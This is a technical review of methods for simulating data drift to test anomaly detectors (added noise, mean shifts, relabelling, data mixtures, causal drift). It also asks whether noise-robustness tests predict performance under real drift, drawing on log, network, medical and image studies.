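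The test favoured the new version, which was trained on examples that paired random devices in the same way as the test's false events. The experimenters also tuned it on Wednesday's data with 5% noise, using attack labels to choose the settings. The results are weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar kinds of noise. An attacker whose connections look random might also benefit if the detector treats them as noise.

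### Monitors for an insulin pump

The 2022 artificial-pancreas study by Zhou and colleagues shows how F1 can rise as noise increases. They trained two monitors to predict whether an insulin command would lead to a hazard, using two simulators with 20 patient profiles. One was an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, and it read the previous 30 minutes of data. The other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without a memory. The researchers called the Gaussian noise on the sensor readings environment noise.

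In the Glucosym simulator, F1 fell by 36.8% for the LSTM and 9.1% for the MLP. The LSTM had a slightly higher F1 on clean data, at 0.93 compared with 0.89. If the losses are relative to those scores, the LSTM fell to about 0.59, well below the MLP at about 0.81.

The LSTM's F1 fell less on the other simulator, T1DS2013. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a different distribution of sensor data and a higher share of faulty samples. The MLP's F1 on T1DS2013 was only 0.71 with clean data but rose with the noise level, probably because new alarms raised its low recall.

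New alarms can raise F1 even if many of them are false. With TP correct alarms among A alarms in total, and P anomalies to find,

F1 = 2TP / (P + A).

Extra alarms increase F1 whenever the fraction of them that are correct is more than half the current F1. For a monitor with an F1 of 0.71, only about 36% of the extra alarms need to be correct.

The scoring rule made such gains easier. Zhou and colleagues used a tolerance window before each hazard, and after one alarm in the window, the later samples in it also counted as detected. As with point adjustment, a chance alarm could therefore make many samples count as detected, while a false alarm outside a window counted only once. The higher F1 is poor evidence that the monitor recognised hazards better. An operator would also have faced more false alarms.

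### Noise presented as drift

Studies of software logs connect noise and drift most directly. Software updates change the wording and order of log messages, and researchers imitate these changes by editing old logs. *OneLog* (2021) describes a test that duplicates, removes and shuffles events in the test logs to emulate such changes. It states that the results may represent performance on logs that have really evolved.

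At a noise ratio of 0.3, F1 fell from 99.99% to 94.11% on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, and from 97.44% to 94.83% on logs from Hadoop, a data-processing system. It did not fall on logs from the BGL supercomputer. The same noise ratio can therefore be a harder test on some systems than on others. Removing events can also make a label wrong, because a sequence that loses its only sign of a failure may look normal but still be labeled an anomaly.

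*EvLog* (2023) also simulates software evolution, by inserting, deleting or replacing a common word in 5% to 30% of log messages. Its developers also tested on logs from software that had actually changed. *LLM meets ML* (2024) uses similar edits at the same ratios. For the HDFS logs, it keeps anomalies at about 2% of the test data, as in the original data, which is a useful precaution because F1 depends on the anomaly rate.

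These edits resemble drift more closely than Gaussian noise does, because updates reword and reorder messages. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the Gaussian noise in its fraud experiment covariate drift.

*In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* calls a rise in noise "virtual drift" and contrasts it with real concept drift. The researchers used their series with rising noise to check that their drift threshold could distinguish the two. In their other test series, the mean moved, and so did the level of readings that counted as normal.

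Some papers add noise to the labels instead of the inputs. *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* simulates gradual drift on an old intrusion dataset by randomly flipping a growing share of labels, up to 8%. At 8%, a detector that was always right before the change would have an accuracy of 92%, even though neither the traffic nor the detector's decisions had changed. Random flips resemble recording errors, as the paper says of its sudden-drift test. Real drift in the relation between inputs and labels, such as that caused by a ban on a particular tool, changes the labels of particular inputs, so a detector could learn the new rule.

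*One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* tests whether a model trained on breast-cancer records can recognise when new patients differ from the training population. The experimenters simulated such patients by placing records just outside the original range of one tumour measurement, then adding noise. The model missed 0.27% of the shifted records at a noise level of 5%, 4.9% at 10% and 8.5% at 30%. The shift became harder to detect as the noise increased because the noise spread the new records back into the original range.

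## Other ways to simulate drift

Added noise widens a distribution without moving it. To simulate other kinds of drift, a tester can shift a feature's mean, change the share of anomalies, relabel records, permute or filter features, mix old data with new, or alter the relationship between variables. These methods take more work than a noise test because the tester must first decide what to change.

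### Shifts and trends in the mean

To simulate a lasting rise or fall, the tester adds the same amount to a feature in every record after a chosen onset:

x'_ij = x_ij + δ_jσ_j,

where δ_j is the size of the shift in standard deviations. For a trend, δ_j grows over time.

Simulating a trend can show how long a detector will remain usable. Suppose the office network monitor raises an alarm when a device opens more connections than the March average plus three standard deviations, and the average then rises by 0.1 standard deviations a week. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate starts at 0.13%, passes 1% in the seventh week and reaches 2.3% after ten weeks. A security team that can handle a false-alarm rate of up to 1% would need to update the monitor by the end of the sixth week.

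The hard part is deciding which features to shift. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* lists 200 multivariate time series from 17 public datasets, and 73 contain drift. The share of features that drift ranges from 2% in a water-treatment dataset to 67% in a medical one, and is below a quarter in ten of the twelve datasets with drift. Shifting every feature would therefore exaggerate most of these drifts. It is better to shift one feature at a time, then groups that would plausibly change together, such as connections and bytes sent.

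### Changes to classes, labels and features

Cerqueira and colleagues developed a framework for adding drift to real data at a known time. They use it to test drift monitors, not anomaly detectors, but a tester can adapt its transformations. The framework works as follows:

1. Shuffle the records of a real dataset to remove any drift it already contains.
2. Choose a random onset. In the experiments, it fell between 50% and 80% of the way through the data.
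3. Transform the records after the onset. For abrupt drift, transform all of them. For gradual drift, raise the probability of transforming a record linearly from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 records, depending on the dataset.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle, a new onset and new random choices. The experiments used 50 trials for each dataset and drift type.

In each trial, a classifier predicts the label of every record and then learns from the correct label. Most of the monitors track the classifier's errors. An alarm counts as correct if it comes after the drift starts and before a deadline 500 to 2,500 records after the drift is complete.

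The researchers compared 14 monitors on seven datasets, including electricity prices, forest types and gas-sensor readings. The table describes their four drift types and gives average F1 scores for three of the monitors under abrupt drift. SEED and STEPD track the classifier's errors, while ABCD(X) tracks only the inputs.

| Drift type | What happens after the onset | SEED | STEPD | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
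| Class prior | Records of one class drop out with a fixed probability | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Label swap | All records of one class take the label of another | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Feature permutation | The features appear in a new, fixed order | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Feature filtering | Records drop out if one feature exceeds its earlier median | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent monitors, but even their scores were modest. Most monitors did worse on gradual drift. Recall alone would have been misleading, because a monitor that raises alarms constantly will always raise one before the deadline. GMA, for example, had a recall of at least 0.97 for every drift type, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

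ABCD(X) could not have detected the label swap, because a swap leaves the inputs unchanged. Cerqueira and colleagues explain its failure on class prior drift the same way, but this is less convincing, because dropping records of one class usually changes the mix of inputs too, which an input monitor could detect.

They also conclude that monitors without labels do better on changes to the features. ABCD(X) was almost perfect on permutation but detected almost nothing on filtering, even though filtering changes one feature substantially. If a feature is normally distributed, removing every value above the median lowers its mean by 0.8 standard deviations and cuts its standard deviation by 40%. ABCD(X) may have missed this change because most datasets had dozens of other features, which may have changed little.

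The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of monitor. On the electricity data with swapped labels, the Page-Hinkley monitor had an F1 score of 0 with two classifiers and 0.78 with a third, close to SEED's 0.82. The researchers still describe the monitors' ranking as largely the same across classifiers.

### Adapting the framework to anomaly detectors

To test an anomaly detector, the tester would freeze it and compare its false-alarm rate and recall on the same later records with and without the transformation. Any natural drift affects both versions, so the tester doesn't need to shuffle the records, which would destroy daily and seasonal patterns, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge.

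Dropping records to change the class rate creates no new inputs. If the detector is frozen and scores each record separately, a tester can therefore calculate the effect of the new rate with the formula for precision instead of simulating it. Simulation is more useful for a detector that keeps learning or recalculates its threshold from recent data.

The label swap needs more adjustment because giving one class the other's label leaves a single class when there are only two. This happens in two of the seven datasets, and it would happen with normal and anomalous records. To simulate a ban on a remote-access tool, for example, the tester should relabel only the records in which somebody used that tool.

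*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* describes a more selective method for data from an online shop. The experimenters define two labelling rules that disagree on about 57% of records, then move from one rule towards the other by drawing new labels at random. In the strong version of sudden drift, the scope is 60%, the severity is 75% and the average strength over time is 40%. Multiplying these three percentages by the 57% disagreement gives the expected share of changed labels, 10.3%. They also store which records were eligible for a change and which labels actually changed, so they can compare a monitor's output with the true amount of drift at each point.

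Relabelling usually changes the anomaly rate too, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* acknowledges about its fraud experiment. To keep the rate constant, a tester can relabel equal numbers of normal records as anomalies and anomalies as normal.

### Mixtures of old and new data

Testers can simulate gradual drift by mixing data from two periods or two systems. This introduces many realistic changes at once, but data from a different system can exaggerate the drift. Carnier and colleagues, for example, switched between test networks to make the drift as strong as possible.

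Another option is to change the real conditions while collecting data. *Catching Every Ripple* uses recordings of flying insects from an optical sensor, with temperature as the controlled condition. A factory could similarly record its machines at several temperatures or speeds. This takes time, but the features then change together as they would in deployment.

Wani, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines*, mixed software logs from 2020 and 2022. The logs came from five services, and they had none from the time between. They sorted the log lines into templates, each covering messages with the same wording, and counted how often each template occurred in every ten-second window. Lines that matched no template from 2020 went into one of two "unknown" categories.

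To simulate the missing years, they drew one random window from 2020 and one from 2022, converted the counts to proportions and combined them:

mixed window = (1 − p) × 2020 window + p × 2022 window,

with p = 0.1 or 0.3. Each simulated sequence had 1,000 windows, and this contamination began at window 501. Contamination that lasted until the end represented drift, while contamination that stopped after 300 windows represented an anomaly. (The caption of the plotted example gives 150 windows instead.) The researchers acknowledge that the distinction between drift and anomalies may be subjective.

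The two cases are statistically identical until the short contamination ends. With p = 0.3 and lasting contamination, the average delay before a correct alarm was between 23 and 200 windows, depending on the service and the monitor's settings. A typical alarm thus came before the 300-window limit, too early to show whether the change was drift or an anomaly. An operator who retrained the detector at the first alarm might teach it to accept a fault as normal. The durations are also short for software drift, since 300 windows cover 50 minutes and the lasting contamination covers 83 minutes.

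The monitor compares how well the old template frequencies and newly estimated ones explain recent windows. In the same tests, a version that used the last 100 windows raised its first alarm after the onset in every run for one service. For two other services, it did so in only 14% and 16% of runs, because it had already raised a false alarm in the rest. Using the full history increased these figures to 70% and 78% but roughly doubled the average delay.

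A much simpler rule, counting unknown lines, would probably have worked better in this simulation. The 2020 windows contain no unknown lines by construction, while at most 1% of the 2022 data matched the old templates, so the count would separate clean windows from contaminated ones almost perfectly. Real drift between 2020 and 2022 probably included stages in which old templates became more or less common before new ones replaced them, and mixing data from the two years doesn't reproduce those stages.

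### Drift and anomalies in the same data

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* explains why drift and anomalies are hard to distinguish when they occur together. During a transition, data may have features of both the old and the new normal behaviour. Recurring anomalies can also look like the start of a new normal pattern. In one example, a pattern of heavy rain in a Canadian town is frequent in August but rare over the whole year, so a detector that uses only overall frequency flags it as an anomaly.

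Testing for this problem requires labels for both drift and anomalies, but few public datasets have them. *A Data Generator to Explore the Interaction Between Anomalies and Concept Drift* (Park, Nehete et al., 2024) therefore introduces CanGene, a tool that adds drift and anomalies to existing time series. The user first adds anomalies, which can be single points, longer stretches or repeating patterns. CanGene creates the repeating patterns with Gaussian noise, so the noise here represents anomalies rather than drift.

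CanGene then simulates drift by switching between two real series. The probability of taking the reading at time t from the new series is

P(new) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − c)/w)),

where c is the centre of the drift and w is its width. The new series supplies about 12% of the readings at the start of the drift, 50% at its centre and 88% at its end. The user can also place a drift just before an anomaly, to test whether a detector still catches the anomaly during the transition.

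Park and colleagues tested three detectors on heart recordings with up to 11 drifts covering up to 40% of the series. NormA and SAND both compare new data with patterns they have learned as normal, and SAND updates those patterns over time. For both, the area under the ROC curve fell as the number or total length of the drifts increased. DAMP, which looks for the most similar earlier stretch of data, was more stable but raised more false alarms on small fluctuations.

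Part of this decline may come from the way CanGene creates transitions. At the centre of a drift, two neighbouring readings have a 50% chance of coming from different series. In the weather example, the temperature could therefore jump back and forth between Norwegian and Greek values from one hour to the next. Such jumps would look anomalous in a real weather record, so a detector could reasonably flag them. Switching between whole days or heartbeats instead of single readings would avoid most of these jumps.

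### A changed relation between variables

Drift can also be a change in how strongly one variable affects another. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, published in May 2026, simulates this with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and a random error. The data came from a survey about mental health in technology workplaces, and a classifier predicted from 22 answers whether a person had sought treatment.

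The researchers first used an algorithm to infer a plausible causal graph from the survey data, with some links fixed in advance. They then fitted an equation for each variable. The equation for treatment has the form

Y = 1 if b + Σ_k β_kx_k + u > 0, and Y = 0 otherwise,

where the x_k are the direct causes, the β_k are their coefficients and u is a random error. The fitted model can generate artificial survey responses. The classifier's precision was 0.796 on both real and generated responses, which suggests that the model reproduced the relations the classifier relied on.

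To simulate drift, the researchers weakened one coefficient:

β' = (1 + δ)β.

The researchers chose the link between treatment and how much a person's mental health interfered with their work. A weaker link represents people who still have difficulties at work but increasingly treat themselves instead of seeking professional help. They lowered δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps to find the breaking point, where precision fell below 0.7. They chose 0.7 because it is 40% above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

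Precision fell from 0.783 to 0.688 over the 20 steps. The researchers also weakened the links of four other important features by up to half, and none had a breaking point. A developer can use this comparison to identify the relation that most needs monitoring after deployment.

The exact breaking point is much less certain. The main result is δ = −0.35, but precision there is 0.717 in the step-by-step results, which is above the limit. The breaking point is −0.28 in the comparison of features and ranges from −0.30 to −0.40 with other causal graphs. Over 50 repetitions, the average was −0.327, with a 95% interval from −0.444 to −0.206. Sampling error explains much of this variation. Each step has only 500 artificial responses, of which the classifier labels roughly 275 as positive, so the precision has a standard error of almost three percentage points. The researchers recommend treating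 the breaking point as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

None of the researchers' input monitors gave a reliable alarm, as expected when only P(Y|X) changes. A monitor based on reconstruction error never raised an alarm. Another, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions), exceeded its limit for at least one feature in 14 of the 21 samples. The researchers attribute these alarms to sampling noise rather than drift, which is plausible with so many features.

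### Comparison with shuffled values

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also compares weakening the link with "replacement noise", which shuffles the answers about interference with work among a growing share of respondents, eventually all of them. Final precision was 0.545 after shuffling and 0.688 after weakening the link. The paper concludes that causal drift produces a different and more realistic kind of failure.

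The difference in precision is weak evidence for that conclusion because the two methods were not applied at equivalent strengths. Shuffling every answer removes the link between answer and treatment, while the causal simulation only halves the link's coefficient. A fairer comparison would match the methods on a common measure, such as the remaining correlation between answer and treatment. Even at the researchers' own settings, neither method had the higher precision throughout. After 30% of the steps, precision was 0.683 with the weakened link and 0.704 with shuffling.

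Shuffling a feature leaves its distribution unchanged, whereas the additive noise used in most noise tests widens it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how causal drift differs from Gaussian noise. It also involves a classifier of survey answers, not an anomaly detector.

For an anomaly detector, weakening the link between an input and the label changes which alarms are correct, but not which inputs trigger them. To change the scores, the tester has to alter a relation between inputs. Suppose two standardised features follow

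x₂ = 0.9x₁ + u,

where u is a normally distributed error with a variance of 0.19. A detector raises an alarm when x₂ is more than three standard deviations of u away from 0.9x₁, so its false-alarm rate is 0.27%. The table compares a halved coefficient with noise at ε = 0.5 on both features. The two changes reduce the correlation to the same value.

| Change | Correlation | Standard deviation of x₂ | False-alarm rate |
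|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.27% |
| Coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 3.7% |
| Noise at ε = 0.5 on both features | 0.72 | 1.12 | 10% |

Noise causes almost three times as many false alarms here as the weaker relation does, although the correlation is the same. Noise also makes x₂ more variable, while the weaker relation makes it less variable. A detector that checks only the range of x₂ would therefore raise more alarms after noise is added and fewer after the relation weakens.

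### Drift caused by an attacker

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes drift caused by an attacker. Only the malicious records change, and the attacker chooses the changes to defeat the deployed model, so replacing the model would change the drift.

An attacker who is trying to evade the detector can be simulated by sending trial inputs to the model and keeping those it classifies as legitimate. The simulated attacker then combines these inputs and varies them slightly to produce many more. Adding random noise does not reproduce this search. If one random change in ten avoids an alarm, a test that adds noise to attacks would give a miss rate of 10%, but an attacker who can try 20 independent changes has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

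### Choosing a method

The table shows what each method changes and what a tester can learn from it about a frozen anomaly detector.

| Method | What it changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | The random error in each value | How does the detector perform when measurements become less precise? |
| Mean shift or trend | The level of chosen features | How far can normal behaviour move before there are too many false alarms? |
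| Changed class rate | The share of anomalies | How many alarms will be correct if attacks become more or less common? |
| Relabelling | Which inputs count as anomalous | How many violations of a new rule will the detector miss? |
| Feature permutation | The position of each feature in the record | What happens if a software update mixes up the data columns? |
| Feature filtering | Which part of a feature's range still occurs | How does the detector perform if some kinds of record stop arriving? |
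| Mixture of old and new data | Many features at once, in a growing share of records | How much new behaviour can the detector handle? |
| Changed relation between inputs | How strongly one feature depends on another | Which learned relations does the detector depend on most? |
| Simulated attacker | Anomalies, in response to the detector's decisions | How easily can an attacker avoid an alarm? |

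## Whether noise tests predict performance under real drift

A developer who picks a detector by its noise test results assumes that models that hold up better under noise also hold up better when the data change naturally. Testing this assumption requires scoring several models on clean data, noisy data and naturally changed data. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for anomaly detectors using random noise and data collected later, and published noise tests rarely include results for the same models on later data. The best evidence comes from image models, so it applies to anomaly detectors only by analogy.

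Even if detectors' losses under noise and drift were perfectly correlated, the noise results alone would not predict the size of the losses under drift. If five detectors lose between 1 and 5 points of recall under noise and exactly ten times as much under drift, the noise test ranks them correctly but greatly understates their losses under drift.

### ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. For synthetic shifts, they altered existing photographs with noise, blur, artificial fog and snow, compression, artistic styles and adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to cause errors. For natural shifts, they used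 seven sets of unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, a newer test set that three of the researchers had helped collect by repeating the original procedure.

The comparison has to allow for clean accuracy. In an example from the paper, one classifier falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on shifted images, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, although it lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness. The curve gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted images from a classifier's clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

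ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on clean images).

If β were 70% for the first classifier and 81% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −5 points.

On ImageNetV2 the curve fits almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00), so clean accuracy alone predicts how an ordinary classifier will do on the new photographs. For the remaining classifiers, most of which had special training for robustness, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for the average over image corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variance, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. They report similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

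The correlation is low partly because there was little variation for the synthetic tests to predict. Among the more accurate classifiers, the highest effective robustness the paper mentions for ImageNetV2 is 2.1 points. But several classifiers did far better than expected on corrupted images and gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2, so a developer who relied on the synthetic tests would have overestimated their robustness to real drift.

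Brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted performance on newly collected images better than the average corruption did, but classifiers trained on brightness changes or blur still had no substantial effective robustness on those images. A less accurate model can also have high effective robustness. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training. All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

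### Choosing a better set of corruptions

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether the choice of corruptions explains such weak results. They measured how far training a network on one of 40 corruptions protected it against another, then sorted the corruptions into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed.

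They drew 1,000 random selections of each kind in the table and applied them to 21 classifiers. For each selection, they correlated the classifiers' average loss of accuracy with their loss on five natural image sets. They used ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of 15 corruptions, for comparison.

| Selection | Corruptions | Mean correlation, five natural sets | Correlation with ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
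| Three from each of 2 categories | 6 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Two from each of 3 categories | 6 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| One from each of 6 categories | 6 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Three from each of 4 categories | 12 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Two from each of 6 categories | 12 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Three from each of 6 categories | 18 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Covering more categories, keeping them balanced and using more corruptions all raised the average correlation. When Laugros and colleagues deliberately unbalanced the selections of 12 corruptions, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.68. These differences are modest, although the paper describes some selections as much more predictive than others, and ImageNetV2 goes against the trend.

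Their categories matter more for noise tests than the exact correlations. Gaussian noise, multiplicative noise and simulated camera noise all fall into one category. Across the 21 classifiers, the losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both belonged to the same category and 0.10 when they did not. A developer may therefore learn little about other kinds of change by adding Laplace and uniform noise to a Gaussian test. Adding a mean shift or changing the relation between features would probably broaden the test more, though nobody seems to have sorted changes to tabular data into such categories.

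### Street scenes in real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger link for a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The study tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The test images were Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at medium strength, and ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

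The average score over all 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on ACDC. The worst score over the 15 had a slightly stronger correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers don't need to photograph real shifts. Their results for single conditions support this conclusion less strongly.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
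|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The study covers 26 combinations of model design and underlying network. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog, so the correlation is probably higher for snow. The study gives no separate correlation for Gaussian noise.

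*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but its result comes from the same benchmark, so it is not an independent replication. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) offer more independent support in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They used an image generator to produce street scenes in unfamiliar conditions and also found that performance on these scenes correlated highly with performance on real images. Such scenes are much closer to an actual change in the world than added noise is.

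### Why the image studies disagree

The likeliest explanation is the measure. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores without controlling for the clean score. A model that segments clean images well will tend to do better on corrupted images and in real snow, and this alone can produce a strong correlation. Let r_sn be the correlation between synthetic and natural scores, and r_sc and r_nc the correlations of each with the clean score. The correlation that remains after accounting for the clean score is

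(r_sn − r_sc r_nc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_nc²)).

If the synthetic and natural scores each had a correlation of 0.87 with the clean score, a raw correlation of 0.76 between them would drop to about 0.01 after controlling for the clean score. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the two correlations with the clean score, so this is only a possibility.

Two ImageNet studies give some evidence that the link between noise tests and performance under real drift depends on how robustness is measured. Both compare performance on standard image corruptions with performance on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy and found a correlation of 0.86, while Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness and found 0.24. Special training does not easily explain the gap, because most of the classifiers used for each figure had it. Differences in clean accuracy may have contributed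 to the higher correlation, since the loss of accuracy can still depend on clean accuracy and the 21 classifiers in that study ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network pretrained on extra images. However, the two studies used different groups of classifiers, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

Resemblance to the weather in ACDC does not seem to be the main reason the synthetic corruptions predict performance on it. If it were, each imitation should predict performance in its own condition best. Synthetic snow does, but synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Most of the 15 corruptions in the successful average also imitate no weather.

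The task may also affect the correlation, but no study has changed only the task while keeping the measure and the type of model constant. Strong correlations are not limited to segmentation, since ImageNet classifiers can also show correlations above 0.7 when researchers measure the loss of accuracy.

A developer who only wants the best detector on later data can use a high raw correlation whatever its cause. But if the correlation comes from the clean score, the developer could have ranked the detectors by that score and skipped the noise test. Effective robustness shows whether the noise test adds information beyond the clean score.

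### Tabular data

Many detectors for payments, network traffic and machines use tabular data rather than images, and synthetic tests may predict real performance less well on tables. A photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, so the same pixels rarely change class, but a table often leaves out variables that affect the outcome. When those variables change, the same recorded features can indicate a different outcome, which is a change in P(Y|X).

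Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used census, traffic-accident and taxi data to train models on one population and test them on another. They split the loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). Changes in P(Y|X) were the main cause in most of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 87% in another.

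They also compared accuracy on the two populations across 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. An R² of 1 would mean that accuracy on the original population perfectly predicts accuracy on the new one.

| Prediction task and change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
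| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Clean accuracy poorly predicted performance under drift in the five geographic comparisons. Liu and colleagues did not run noise tests, but noise added to old records cannot reveal a new relation between features and labels. The share due to P(Y|X) only roughly indicates how poorly clean accuracy predicts performance, since the taxi data had the largest share but a higher R² than the other geographic comparisons.

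The result was far more favourable for the only natural change over time, from 2010 to 2017, which had an R² of 0.75 and little change in P(Y|X). Concept drift is a change over time, so this row may be the most relevant, but it is a single case.

The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Because this is a later version of the same paper, it adds data but is not an independent check.

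*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports a more optimistic result. Across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy before and after a shift had a correlation of 0.81. But this figure pools the tasks, and models tend to score high on an easy task both before and after a shift. Suppose three models score 94%, 95% and 96% on an easy task before a shift and 91%, 90% and 89% after it. On a hard task, they score 69%, 70% and 71% before and 66%, 65% and 64% after. The pooled correlation is 0.99, although the shift reverses the order of the models in both tasks.

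All of these models were classifiers trained on labels. Input drift can harm an anomaly detector more, so for detectors its form matters too.

### The nearest tests on anomaly and intrusion detection

Zaro accidentally came closest to a direct test. He had planned to use altered copies of known attacks as substitutes for new ones, and included a few families of unseen attacks only as a check. The altered copies failed that check, so he made the failure the subject of the study.

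The table compares four classifiers at thresholds intended to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. The middle column gives each classifier's lowest detection rate under any alteration of up to 0.2 standard deviations, including alterations found by searching for ways to evade it. For the last column, Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data and tested each classifier on the removed family.

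| Classifier | Altered known attacks detected | Unseen attack families detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40% |
| FT-Transformer | about 95% | 23% |
| 1D-CNN | 91% | 26% |

Random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to alterations but differed by 36 points on unseen attacks. Zaro concludes that the two measures agree at most on a coarse ranking. Tests with the alterations also overstated detection of unseen attacks for every classifier, by 24 to 72 points. The gap remained with an Isolation Forest and an autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic.

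Zaro also trained three of the classifiers on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. Detection of known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2% for the 1D-CNN, which was the least robust to alterations, and by no more than half a percentage point for the other two, which agrees with the claim. But false-alarm rates rose to 1.6% for both the 1D-CNN and the random forest, and to 1.4% for XGBoost, so robustness to altered attacks did not predict the rise in false alarms. Three classifiers and five days of traffic are too few to settle the question, and targeted alterations are a different test from random noise.

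Other studies test both noise and drift but don't isolate the relation between them. *Finding Time Series Anomalies using Granular-ball Vector Data Description* (2025) reports that a detector called KShapeAD maintained its performance under drift but performed markedly worse under noise. If that held generally, a noise test would wrongly suggest that the detector can't handle drift. However, the drifting series came from spacecraft data and the noisy series from a Yahoo collection, so the datasets may explain the difference.

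In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) used artificial image changes to make a factory-inspection detector more robust to real ones. They varied the lighting, colour and background of normal images, recorded how the detector's internal features moved, and removed movement in those directions from the anomaly scores. On real photographs, this removed 52% of the error energy (the sum of squared errors) from normal areas when the background had changed, 44% when the lighting had changed, and 40% when nothing had changed. The artificial changes therefore captured something specific about real background changes, but little about real lighting changes.

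*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) found that changes in how images were captured lowered detectors' area under the ROC curve by 10 to 34 points. According to the paper, results on clean images may not predict performance on a production line. But both of the shifts it tested were synthetic, so it can't show whether results under synthetic shifts predict that performance.

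### A validation with five detectors

Suppose a developer ranks five detectors by their false-alarm rates under noise, waits six months, and ranks them again on the new data.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank under noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on later data | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n detectors without ties is

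r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 8, so r_s = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

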